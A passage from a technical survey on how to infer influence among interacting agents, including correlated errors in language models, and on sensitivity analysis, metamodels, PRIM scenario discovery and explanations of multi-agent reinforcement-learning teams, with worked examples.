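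The evidence for faster reactions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of the total n. It seems unwise to treat an estimate near 1 as a measure of how close a market is to a crash.

### Acting alike without influence

Common causes, such as busy days, are the main obstacle to inferring influence from timing. If A reacts to news after one second and B reacts to the same news after three, A's actions predict B's perfectly. Both Granger's test and transfer entropy would then indicate that A influences B, even though stopping A would not change what B does.

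Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that the problem is general. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, they may be friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. The second explanation is especially hard to rule out when nobody has measured how much each of them likes thrills. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills and, since the two are friends, that Ian does too. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if it has no effect on him.

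Taking account of Ian's past behavior doesn't remove this link, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. One-sided friendships don't solve the problem either. Some researchers had hoped to use them to detect influence, because if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. But Shalizi and Thomas found such an asymmetry even in a simulated network without any influence.

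Influence can be identified if the investigator can measure the traits that drive either the behavior or the friendships. These traits may be easier to measure for AI agents than for people, because an operator can look up an agent's model, prompt and data sources. Outsiders usually can't, and even the operator may not know what training data two models had in common.

Language models often make the same mistakes without any contact with each other. The 60% agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models,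 even when they came from different companies.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen agents built on these models could therefore give a client the same bad advice without exchanging any messages.

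*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome moves all three errors in the same direction. Forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if their reasons differed.

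Similarity and influence can also reinforce each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model adopts another's wrong answer more readily if it was already leaning toward that answer. In such cases, there may be no clean way to divide the error between influence and similarity.

### What can separate influence from a common cause

Spiro also tested whether language models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, the human forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict. But both were moving toward the truth, and once Spiro accounted for that, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. ChatGPT also became available to everyone at once, which left no comparison group.

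A staggered change can help distinguish influence between agents from the effect of a shared model. Suppose a company updates the model behind its customers' trading agents, a few customers at a time. If each agent's behavior changes only when its own model does, the shared model is the likely cause. If agents still on the old model also change soon after their trading partners get the new one, that suggests their partners influenced them. The comparison is reliable only if the order of the updates is unrelated to how the agents were already going to behave.

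Random intervention gives the strongest evidence. In the news example, an operator could stop A from acting on randomly chosen days. If B buys on 80% of days either way, A's action has no average effect on whether B buys. If B buys on 80% of the days when A acts and 50% of the days when it doesn't, about 36 days of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference, by the formula given earlier for reruns. An investigator who looked only at A and C would still miss the exclusive-or rule, because C buys half the time whatever A does. To find the rule, the investigator would have to compare how often C buys under all four combinations of A's and B's actions.

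Records of which messages each agent had access to can't establish that agent A influenced agent B, but they can rule it out if they show that nothing A did could have reached B before B acted. Ruling out influence is difficult in a market, because traders who never exchange messages still see the same prices.

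## Sensitivity analysis and metamodels of agent-based simulations

Nobody can stop a real trading firm on randomly chosen days to see how its rivals respond. In a simulated market, a researcher can stop any trader as often as computing time allows. Sensitivity analysis uses this freedom to measure how much a simulation's results change when its inputs change. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the outputs to explain and a range for each input.
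2. Decide how many times to repeat each setting, since chance affects the results.
3. Screen out inputs that hardly matter.
4. Compute an index of importance for each remaining input.
5. If runs are slow, fit a metamodel, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation.
6. Check the metamodel against runs it was not fitted to.

With a slow simulation, researchers often fit the metamodel first and compute the indices from it.

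### Outputs, ranges and repeats

In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simulation in which foxes hunt bandicoots (small marsupials) and bandicoots eat grass. The simulation has 13 inputs, such as the energy a bandicoot gains from a meal. The output is 0 if both species die out, 0.5 if only the bandicoots survive and 1 if both survive.

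The choice of ranges can decide which inputs look important. In the first round, the share of grassland open to hunting ranged from 0% to 100% and explained 25.7% of the variance in the output. Heavy hunting mostly led to extinction, so the researchers cut the range to 0–30% and narrowed two other ranges. The same input then explained only 3.0% of the variance, although the rules of the simulation had not changed.

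To choose the number of repeats, they used the formula

repeats = (1.96 × σ / margin of error)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs at the same setting. For a margin of 0.1, the average over all settings was about 20, so they ran every setting 20 times. The settings near a tipping point need far more. If half the runs end in extinction and half in coexistence, σ is 0.5 and the formula gives 96.

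### One-at-a-time changes and Morris screening

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time from a base setting. In *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016) recommend starting with an extended version of this method because it helps uncover the mechanisms behind the results. They also found that none of the methods they compared gave a complete picture.

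A small formula shows what one-at-a-time changes can miss. Suppose that

Y = X1 + X2·X3

where the inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. If the base setting is 0 for all three, changing X2 alone has no effect, because X3 is still 0 and so is the product. The same goes for X3. Only X1 seems to matter.

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, makes the same kind of change from many starting points. The researcher picks a random setting, changes one input by a fixed step, keeps that change, then changes the next input, and so on until every input has moved once. Each change gives an elementary effect:

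(Y after the change − Y before it) / size of the step

For each input, the researcher then computes the average absolute value of its effects and the standard deviation of the effects. In the example, the effect of X1 is always 1. The effect of X2 equals the value of X3, so if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, its average absolute value is about 0.8 and its standard deviation is 1. Screening would therefore keep all three inputs. The large standard deviation means that the effect of X2 varies with the starting point, but the researcher can't tell from it whether the variation comes from another input or from a curved effect of X2 itself.

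With ten inputs, each path through the inputs takes 11 settings. Twenty paths with 20 repeats of each setting come to 4,400 runs.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that the input explains alone:

variance of (average Y for a given X1) / variance of Y

The total index also includes the input's interactions with others. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is fixed:

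average of (variance of Y with all inputs except X1 fixed) / variance of Y

In the example, X1 and the product X2·X3 are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, so the variance of Y is 2. For a given X1, the average of Y is X1, which has a variance of 1, so the first-order index of X1 is 1/2 = 0.5. For a given X2, the average of Y is always 0, because X1 and X3 both average 0, so the first-order index of X2 is 0. When X1 and X3 are fixed, the variance of Y is X3², which averages 1, so the total index of X2 is 1/2 = 0.5.

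| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Looking only at the first-order indices would lead an analyst to discard X2 and X3, which together produce half the variance. The total indices add up to 1.5 because they count the interaction in full for both X2 and X3. Shapley values would assign each of the two a quarter of the variance.

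Computing the indices takes many runs. A common method draws two random samples of settings. For each input, it then makes another copy of the first sample in which that input's values come from the second. Ten inputs require 12 samples, so with 1,000 settings per sample and 20 repeats, the total is

1,000 × (10 + 2) × 20 = 240,000 runs

In the segregation study described below, 1,000 runs took about a day and a half. At that rate, 240,000 would take almost a year.

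### Fitting and checking a metamodel

A metamodel, also called a surrogate, is trained on simulation results from perhaps a few hundred input settings and can then predict the results for thousands more in seconds. In *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, Semenova (2025) notes that choosing settings at random can leave gaps, while a regular grid quickly becomes too large. With ten inputs and ten values of each, a grid has ten billion points. A common alternative is Latin hypercube sampling. For 200 settings, it divides each input's range into 200 slices and uses every slice exactly once.

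*Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations*, a review by Norton, Bergman and colleagues (2025), compares the main kinds of metamodel:

- A Gaussian process predicts a new result as a weighted average of known results, with most weight on similar settings. It also estimates its own uncertainty. It slows down as the data grow, and the usual assumption of smoothness can fail at a tipping point.
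- A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines many decision trees that split the inputs at thresholds. It copes well with sudden jumps but is harder to interpret than a single tree.
- A neural network can capture complicated relationships among many inputs, but it usually needs a lot of data and may fit the noise in them.

Researchers should test a metamodel on settings that were not used to train it. This requires keeping all repeated runs of a setting in the same group when splitting the data. Researchers can measure the size of the metamodel's errors and check whether its stated uncertainty matches them. Semenova adds that performance on the intended task is often more informative than raw accuracy.

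A metamodel's accuracy should also be compared with simple guessing and with the best accuracy possible. In the second round of the fox and bandicoot study, a neural network correctly predicted the outcome of 80.1% of runs. Always guessing coexistence would have been right 58% of the time. Because runs at the same setting can end differently, even a perfect prediction of the typical outcome at each setting would have been right only 89.6% of the time. The network therefore achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over always guessing coexistence.

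### Sixteen metamodels of one simulation

In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) compared 16 metamodels of Thomas Schelling's segregation model. Agents of several types occupy cells on a grid. An agent stays where it is if the share of its neighbors of a different type is below a threshold, and otherwise moves to a random empty cell. The five inputs are this threshold, the density of agents, the number of types, the size of the grid and how far agents can see.

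The researchers ran 200 settings five times each. They recorded whether all the agents settled within 1,000 steps and how sparse the final pattern was, meaning how many empty cells and different neighbors an agent had for each similar neighbor. They trained the metamodels on 50 settings and tested them on the other 150.

No metamodel was in the top three on every measure. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on other tables of data, was best at predicting sparsity, but its typical error of 4.3 was still large compared with an average sparsity of about 7.6. A quadratic formula came second with an error of 6.4, ahead of the random forest and the Gaussian process. A Gaussian process was among the best at predicting whether the agents settled, with simple linear regression close behind. Trying a simple formula first, as the researchers recommend, seems sensible.

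They then applied explanation tools to the metamodels. One tool, a partial dependence plot, shows the average prediction as one input varies. For X2 in the earlier formula, this plot is a flat line because the effects at positive and negative values of X3 cancel out. Plotting a separate curve for each combination of the other inputs would show some curves rising and others falling. Another tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values to divide a single prediction among the inputs.

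Saves and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of a segregation model depended heavily on the metamodel. With a random forest as the metamodel, the threshold mattered most for whether agents settled, and density mattered most for sparsity. A nearest-neighbor metamodel gave weight to almost every input. They concluded that in most cases the explanations described the metamodel rather than the segregation model.

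They suggest trusting an explanation more when several accurate but different metamodels produce it. In their tests, metamodels with similar predictions tended to give similar explanations. This is somewhat reassuring, but metamodels trained on the same 50 settings can also be wrong in the same way. Changing the supposedly important input in the simulation itself, at a few new settings, is a more direct check.

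### When most of the variance comes from interactions

For the second round of the predator–prey study, Saves and colleagues (2026) ran each of 650 new settings 20 times, for a total of 13,000 runs. The table compares the results of a linear analysis with Sobol indices computed from the neural network, as percentages of the variance.

| Input | Linear analysis | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
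| Energy a bandicoot gains from eating | 0.1 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Share of grassland open to hunting | 3.0 | 4.7 | 38.7 |
| Energy a fox gains from eating | 2.9 | 2.2 | 28.6 |
| Hunting quota for foxes | 4.1 | 2.1 | 21.8 |

The bandicoots' energy is the most important input by the total index, but it appears almost irrelevant in the linear analysis, where foxes and hunting appear to matter most. The researchers attribute 69% of the variance to interactions between inputs. For example, opening more land to hunting made coexistence more likely when bandicoots gained a lot of energy from eating, but less likely when they gained little. These two effects partly cancel when averaged, as they do for X2.

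The columns aren't strictly comparable, though. The linear analysis used the outcomes of individual runs, which vary by chance, while the Sobol indices used the network's predicted probability of coexistence, which doesn't. The indices also describe the network rather than the simulation itself, so they include any errors in the relationships it learned.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose Y equals X1, while X2 has no effect on Y but has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. If both inputs follow a normal distribution, the first-order index of X2 is 0.8², or 0.64, because knowing X2 helps predict X1. The total index of X1 falls to 0.36, although X1 alone determines Y. Drawing the two inputs independently avoids the problem but may produce combinations that could never occur.

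Some inputs exist only if a simulated person makes a certain choice. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in MAELIA, a detailed simulation of farming. A farmer can fertilize wheat up to three times, and the third dose has no size if the farmer applies only two. Computing ordinary Sobol indices would require inventing a value for the missing dose, which the researchers argue distorts the result and hides the influence of the earlier choice.

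They arranged 14 inputs as a tree of decisions, sampled 5,000 valid schedules for growing wheat on one plot, and averaged each schedule's results over ten years of weather. Their method compares pairs of schedules to measure whether similar schedules lead to similar results, rather than dividing the variance in results among the inputs. It treats a skipped operation as absent instead of making up a value for it.

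Fertilizer doses accounted for 66% of the measured dependence for yield and 47% for nitrogen leaching. Harvest date was the most important single input for changes in soil carbon. Most of the dependence came from inputs acting separately, unlike in the predator–prey simulation.

An input that is often absent gets a low score even if it matters a great deal when present. The researchers therefore also divided each score by the square of the share of schedules in which the input was active, then rescaled the results. For yield, this reversed the order:

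| Fertilizer dose | Schedules that include it | Share of dependence | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| Second | 50% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| Third | 25% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

Before rescaling, the adjustment multiplies the third dose's score by 16 and the first dose's by only 1.8, so much of the reversal comes from the adjustment. The unadjusted share is better for explaining differences among all the schedules, while the adjusted share is better for advising a farmer who will certainly fertilize three times.

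Despite the paper's title, Pianet and colleagues replaced the simulated farmers' decision rules with fixed schedules in this experiment, to gain full control over the inputs. A farmer following MAELIA's usual rules might delay sowing in wet weather, but these farmers could not. The results therefore measure the effects of farmers' actions, but not of how farmers react to events.

### Why good predictions can mislead about interventions

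A metamodel can predict ordinary runs well and still be wrong about a policy that none of those runs included. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues demonstrated this in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), using a simulated epidemic on a grid where people catch a disease from their neighbors and later recover. The policy is a lockdown that sets the chance of infection to zero for a few steps.

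The researchers trained two versions of each metamodel, one only on runs in which the chance of infection never changed and the other also on runs with lockdowns. The most accurate metamodel combined standard epidemic equations with a neural network. Its first version had about 30% less error than the second on runs without lockdowns, but 5.5 times as much error on a test set that included them. In one example, the first version predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. A test using only runs without lockdowns would have favored this version.

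Their method trains a metamodel to agree with the simulation under intervention. It compares two routes to a result:

- Impose the lockdown in the simulation, then count how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered.
- Translate the lockdown into the metamodel's own terms, then let the metamodel predict those counts.

Training adjusts both the metamodel and the translation to reduce the average difference between the two routes over a chosen set of interventions. The average can be small even when the error for one intervention is large. The results also depend on this set. Every lockdown in the experiment lasted about five steps, so the results provide little evidence about longer ones.

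Training on interventions can also make ordinary predictions worse. After training with lockdowns, a metamodel that used only the epidemic equations had about four times as much error on ordinary runs. Those equations ignore where people are on the grid and were perhaps too simple to fit both situations.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes a check for whether a metamodel leaves out details that matter, which disturbs those details and looks for a change in the simulation's overall result. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a metamodel can treat a country's voters as a single agent that sets a level of pollution, though this example is mainly a theoretical illustration.

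### Regimes and random seeds

Averaging over repeats can hide a complete change in behavior. In a simulation where agents choose between left and right, about half choose right in every run if they ignore one another. If they copy one another strongly, they all end up on the same side, and that side is the right in half of the runs. The average share choosing right is 50% in both cases, so the strength of copying has a Sobol index of zero for that average. It would have a high index if the output were the share of agents on the more popular side.

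It therefore helps to analyze the variation between repeats as well as their average. In the segregation study, the agents settled in some repeats but not others at 16 of the 200 settings. Uncertainty about whether they would settle was highest near a tipping point in the threshold, whose location depended on density. An index that averages over the whole input space can't show where such a boundary lies. Finding the boundary requires a search for the regions that produce each outcome.

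Testing the random seed (the number that starts a simulation's random draws) as an input doesn't solve this problem, because seeds are arbitrary labels. There is no reason for seed 3 to favor coexistence more than seed 4. In the first round of the predator–prey study, the seed explained almost none of the variance. Chance still made about 5% of runs end differently from the typical run at the same setting.

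### Prompts and models as inputs

When the simulated agents are language models, the prompt's wording and the choice of model are also inputs. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers described the same personality either plainly or in a more descriptive style. With GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. Across the formats they tried, the largest change in cooperation was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

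Testing one agent alone would not have predicted these effects. The same change of style shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Studies differ on how much a prompt's wording affects the results. *Bias Cascade* (2026) finds that whether a simulation reproduces known social effects depends on the model and the wording, but not on the number of agents or the background information they get. *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling* (2026) tests whether the estimated effects of housing conditions keep the same direction when a prompt is paraphrased. They did in 93.3% of cases for DeepSeek, 82.8% for Claude and 57.3% for GPT-OSS, compared with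 about 50% expected by chance. By contrast, *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) reports that an epidemic simulation was robust to changes in wording, context and the agents' names.

*An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) compares prompts that gave agents different information, such as what a family member had already decided. People might react to that information too, so sensitivity to it is not necessarily a flaw. A large effect is more worrying when two prompts mean the same thing, because the result then depends on a choice of wording that doesn't correspond to anything in the world being simulated.

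Researchers could treat the model and the wording as two more inputs, with a list of options for each. By the earlier formula, increasing the inputs from ten to twelve raises the number of runs from 240,000 to 280,000. The amount of computation in each run is a larger problem. A social media simulation by Ye and colleagues has 100 agents and 15 rounds, so a run can require up to 1,500 decisions, and 280,000 runs could require 420 million. Most studies will have to test only a few models and wordings, and their conclusions may not hold when a provider replaces one of those models.

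## Finding the conditions under which a simulation produces an outcome

A Sobol index can show that traders' borrowing matters for crashes, but not how much borrowing is dangerous, or in combination with what. Scenario discovery looks for such conditions. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, developed it in the early 2000s to find the circumstances in which a proposed policy would fail. It has three basic steps:

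1. Run the simulation at many combinations of inputs, spread over the full range of each.
2. Mark the runs that show the outcome of interest, such as a price drop of more than 20%.
3. Use an algorithm to find simple rules that describe where the marked runs come from.

A typical rule might be "borrowing above 60% and fewer than ten large buyers". Such a rule describes a box, which for two inputs is a rectangle on a graph.

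### Coverage and density

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 simulated markets crash, and that a box contains 120 of the runs, including 80 of the crashes. Coverage is the share of all crashes that fall in the box, here 80/100, or 80%. Density is the share of runs in the box that are crashes, here 80/120, or about 67%, compared with 10% across all runs.

Raising density usually lowers coverage, and vice versa. Tighter limits might include 60 runs, 54 of which crash, for a density of 90% but a coverage of only 54%. Looser limits might include 300 runs, 95 of which crash, for a coverage of 95% but a density of 32%. A regulator who wants to avoid crashes would probably prefer the looser limits. Simplicity also matters, and analysts often measure it by the number of inputs a rule restricts.

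Density usually gives every combination of inputs within the chosen ranges equal weight, although some may be far more likely than others in reality, so it isn't a forecast of how likely the outcome is.

### How PRIM finds a box

The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
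2. List the slices that could come off. For a numerical input, these are the runs with the highest values and those with the lowest, typically 5% or 10% of the runs in the box. For an input with categories, each category is a slice.
3. Remove the slice that most improves the box, for example by raising its density.
4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size, then try adding thin slices back.
5. Let the analyst pick one of the boxes produced along the way.
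6. To look for a second region, set aside the runs in the chosen box and start again with the rest.

The definition of "improves" in step 3 can change the result. Suppose that removing one category would take out 300 of the 1,000 runs, including ten crashes, and raise the density from 10% to 12.9%, while trimming a numerical input would take out 50 runs, none of them crashes, and raise the density to 10.5%. PRIM's original criterion picks the category because the resulting density is higher. A gentler criterion divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, so it picks the trim. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, compared the two criteria on a European energy model with 46 inputs of mixed types. The gentler criterion gave boxes with better coverage and density. When all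 the inputs were continuous, the choice of criterion made almost no difference.

The main alternative to PRIM is a classification tree, which splits all the runs in two at a threshold, then splits each part again. If every split halved the runs, four splits would reduce 1,000 runs to about 60, whereas PRIM would take about 55 steps if it peeled off 5% at a time. A poor early cut therefore does less damage in PRIM. A tree is automatic and can handle several outcomes at once, but it often breaks up one region into many boxes, while PRIM can put two separate regions into one box.

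### When a renewable-energy policy would cost too much

In 2010, Bryant and Lempert used PRIM to study a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know when the policy would be unacceptably expensive. Their simulation calculated costs from nine uncertain inputs. They ran it with 882 combinations of input values, and the policy cost too much in 89 of them.

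A software tutorial, EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, repeats the analysis with their data. Its boxes show the trade-off between coverage and density:

| Inputs restricted | Runs in the box | Too expensive | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Three | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Four | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Six | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

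The box with three restrictions has these limits:

- The supply of cheap biomass is below about 756 million tons, in a range of 450 to 1,000.
- The backstop price of biomass, roughly what more of it costs once the cheap supply runs out, is above $150 per ton, in a range of $90 to $200.
- A 10% rise in price reduces demand for transport by no more than 4.2%, in a range of 2% to 8%.

The policy tends to cost too much when cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative is expensive and people keep driving anyway. PRIM found no acceptable second box, because the best candidate among the remaining runs had a density of 35%, below the required 80%. A tree fitted to the same data produced eight boxes, and the two densest together had a coverage of 83% and a density of 57%.

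### Checking for chance findings

An algorithm that tries many limits will find some that fit only by luck. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presents software that checks for this with a test of reproducibility and a test of approximate statistical significance.

The reproducibility test reruns PRIM on random samples of the data. In ten samples, EMA Workbench restricted the three inputs above every time, the cost of producing biofuel nine times, and no other input more than twice.

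The significance test checks whether chance could explain the improvement from each limit. Adding the limit on production cost raised the share of runs in the box that were too expensive from 71.6% (68 of 95) to 77.0% (67 of 87). If each of 87 runs had a 71.6% chance of being too expensive, the probability that at least 67 of them were would be about 16%. The tutorial drops this limit because luck could easily explain the improvement, even though the limit did well in the first test. For the other three limits, the probability is below 1 in 100,000. These figures are only "quasi-p-values", because PRIM used the same runs to choose the limits.

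New runs would be a more convincing test. If the true density of the market box is 67%, 100 new runs inside it should produce roughly 58 to 76 crashes. A much lower number would suggest that the box's limits fit noise in the original data.

### Regions that are not boxes

Boxes work badly when a high value of one input can make up for a low value of another. The price of the fly book grows without limit when the product of the two sellers' factors exceeds 1. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know this samples both factors evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Prices then grow in 44% of the runs, and three possible rules do this well:

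| Rule | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors above 1 | 57% | 100% |
| Both factors above 0.8 | 92% | 82% |
| Product above 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first rule excludes the real case, in which profnath's factor was 0.9983. The second includes it, but also includes the case where both factors are 0.9 and prices fall. Neither rule shows that the factors multiply, which explains the outcome.

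Algorithms that allow slanted boundaries have not clearly solved this problem. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) tested three algorithms on a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, with blurred edges. PRIM's single box had 79% coverage and 80% density. An ordinary tree needed three boxes to reach 70% coverage and 86% density. A tree with slanted splits reached 80% coverage and 84% density, but it split the rectangle into two regions and its rules were the hardest to read. A limit on 0.6 times one input minus 0.4 times another is hard to explain to a decision-maker or act on. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM still seems the best choice, though they compared the algorithms on only two shapes, each with two inputs.

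### Simulations of interacting agents

In the first round of the fox and bandicoot study, both species died out in 60% of 3,250 runs. Saves and colleagues used a regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a category, to find out where this happened. It identified two sets of conditions:

- Hunters can use more than 31% of the grassland, and the hunting quota for bandicoots is above 18%.
- Hunters can use less than 31% of the grassland, but a bandicoot gains fewer than 4 units of energy from a meal.

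On the scale from 0 (both species extinct) to 1 (both alive), the runs averaged 0.08 under the first set of conditions and 0.07 under the second. Any run with survivors scores at least 0.5, so at least 84% of the first set of runs and 86% of the second must have ended with both species extinct.

Random variation between repeats makes it harder to mark which runs produced the outcome. *Reading Between the Boxes* (Sher, 2024) applied scenario discovery to a simulation of coastal households and firms adapting to climate change, looking for tipping points in population. Sher averaged the repeats of each setting, as is common, but concluded that averaging is unsuitable for such complex models because it can hide distinct kinds of behavior.

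Marking each run separately avoids this, but it limits the density a box can reach. If every setting in a region leads to a crash 70% of the time, no box within that region can reliably have a density above 70%.

### Searching for inputs that break a conclusion

Random sampling can miss a small but important region. If one combination in 10,000 produces a crash, 1,000 random runs have a 90% chance of including no crash. Active nonlinear tests, which Miller (1998) introduced in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, search for such regions directly.

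The researcher starts with a conclusion, such as "this trading limit prevents crashes", decides how far each input may move, and then searches within those ranges for inputs that make the conclusion fail. A genetic algorithm, for example, runs the simulation with a set of input combinations, keeps those that come closest to a crash, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats. In the earlier formula Y = X1 + X2·X3, a search for a high Y can reveal that raising X2 and X3 together has a large effect.

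Miller tested World3, a well-known model of global dynamics, and found small but powerful nonlinear effects that might point to weaknesses in it. One failure disproves a claim that a policy always works within the allowed ranges. But it doesn't show how common failures are, and the search may have found a combination of values that is very unlikely in reality. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove the claim, because it may have missed the combinations that cause one.

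A similar search can look for varied scenarios rather than failures. *Scenario search* applies this approach to Schelling's segregation model and reports scenarios that are more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than those from three existing methods.

### Different rules, same pattern

These methods explain a real event only if the simulated agents behave enough like the real ones, and reproducing the outcome is weak evidence that they do.

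Suppose the share of households with solar panels follows this S-shaped curve, where t₀ is the time at which half of them have panels:

share at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Word of mouth can produce a logistic (S-shaped) curve of solar panel adoption if households mix at random and those without panels adopt at a rate equal to a constant k times the share that already have them. A steadily falling price can produce the same curve without any contact between households, if each household buys when the price reaches its personal limit and those limits have a suitable bell-shaped distribution. No amount of data on total adoption could then distinguish the two explanations. But freezing the price would stop adoption if the falling price were driving it, and would have no effect if word of mouth were.

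Schubotz, Chappin and Scholz (2025), in *Structural Sculpting*, systematically searched for alternative rules for a simulation of Dutch households deciding whether to get solar panels. They had a program add, remove and reorder the procedures that make up each step, then compared the results with adoption in the 12 Dutch provinces from 2012 to 2019. Only 444 of 20,000 runs produced a changing adoption curve, but almost 60% of those fit all 12 provinces well enough to pass. Some of the best-performing versions included different procedures and ran them in very different orders.

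The test was lenient. Depending on the province, 62% to 77% of the 444 runs passed, and the measure of fit allowed the program to stretch or compress time. A stricter test would have left fewer alternatives, but it couldn't distinguish between rules that produce the same curve.

### Matching several patterns at once

Pattern-oriented modeling, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005, addresses this problem by requiring a simulation to reproduce several patterns at once, such as the adoption curve and the locations of the panels. If people mostly talk to their neighbors, word of mouth should produce clusters of panels. Clusters would count against the simplest version of the price explanation, because personal price limits scattered at random across the map should not produce them.

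Clusters of adoption would not establish that word of mouth drives it. Neighbors often have similar incomes, so their price limits may be similar too, and a falling price would also produce clusters. A pause in the price decline would be a better test, because adoption should continue through the pause if word of mouth drives it and stop if price does.

The number of patterns matters less than how different they are. If each pattern independently ruled out 90% of the candidates, three patterns would reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. But the 12 Dutch adoption curves are all of the same kind. About 60% of the 444 runs fit the curve for every province and about 25% fit none, so checking all 12 provinces instead of one could have changed the result for only the remaining 15% or so.

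Even when a simulation must match a demanding set of patterns, researchers can choose only among the rules they thought to include. The program in the Dutch study could rearrange existing procedures but not invent new ones. If the real cause was a subsidy that the simulation left out, the best-fitting version would still give a wrong explanation. Direct evidence about individual decisions, such as households' stated reasons for buying panels, could reveal a cause that the adoption data alone might not.

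## Explaining the behavior of trained agent teams to human observers

Anyone with access to a team of agents trained by reinforcement learning can copy the agents' policies and run them as often as they like. The copies contain all the rules the agents follow, whereas a simulation can fail to explain an outcome because its builders left out the rule that mattered. But the policies are usually neural networks, so nobody can read the rules from them. Someone supervising a team of rescue robots wants to know which robot does what, in which order, which robots have to wait for others, and why the team doesn't follow another plan that looks better.

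In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action. The supervisor's questions cover all three, but most researchers have worked on explaining one agent at a time. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have developed methods for explaining teams in a series of papers since 2022.

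### Task charts and answers about actions

The method in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) starts by running the trained team many times and building a simplified graph of its behavior. In one example, a drone and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. Each node records yes-or-no features of each robot, such as whether it detects the victim, and each link records how often the team moved from one node to another. With six features per robot, the graph has 63 nodes and 577 links.

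That is too much for a person to take in, so the software looks for the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities p of its links. If each link has a length of −ln(p), the most probable path is also the shortest, and a standard algorithm can find it. The software then turns the path into a chart:

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
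|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Victim | – | Fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | Obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim | Obstacle | – |

The most probable path can still be unlikely. This one has eight nodes, and if each of its seven steps had a probability of 80%, the team would follow it only 21% of the time.

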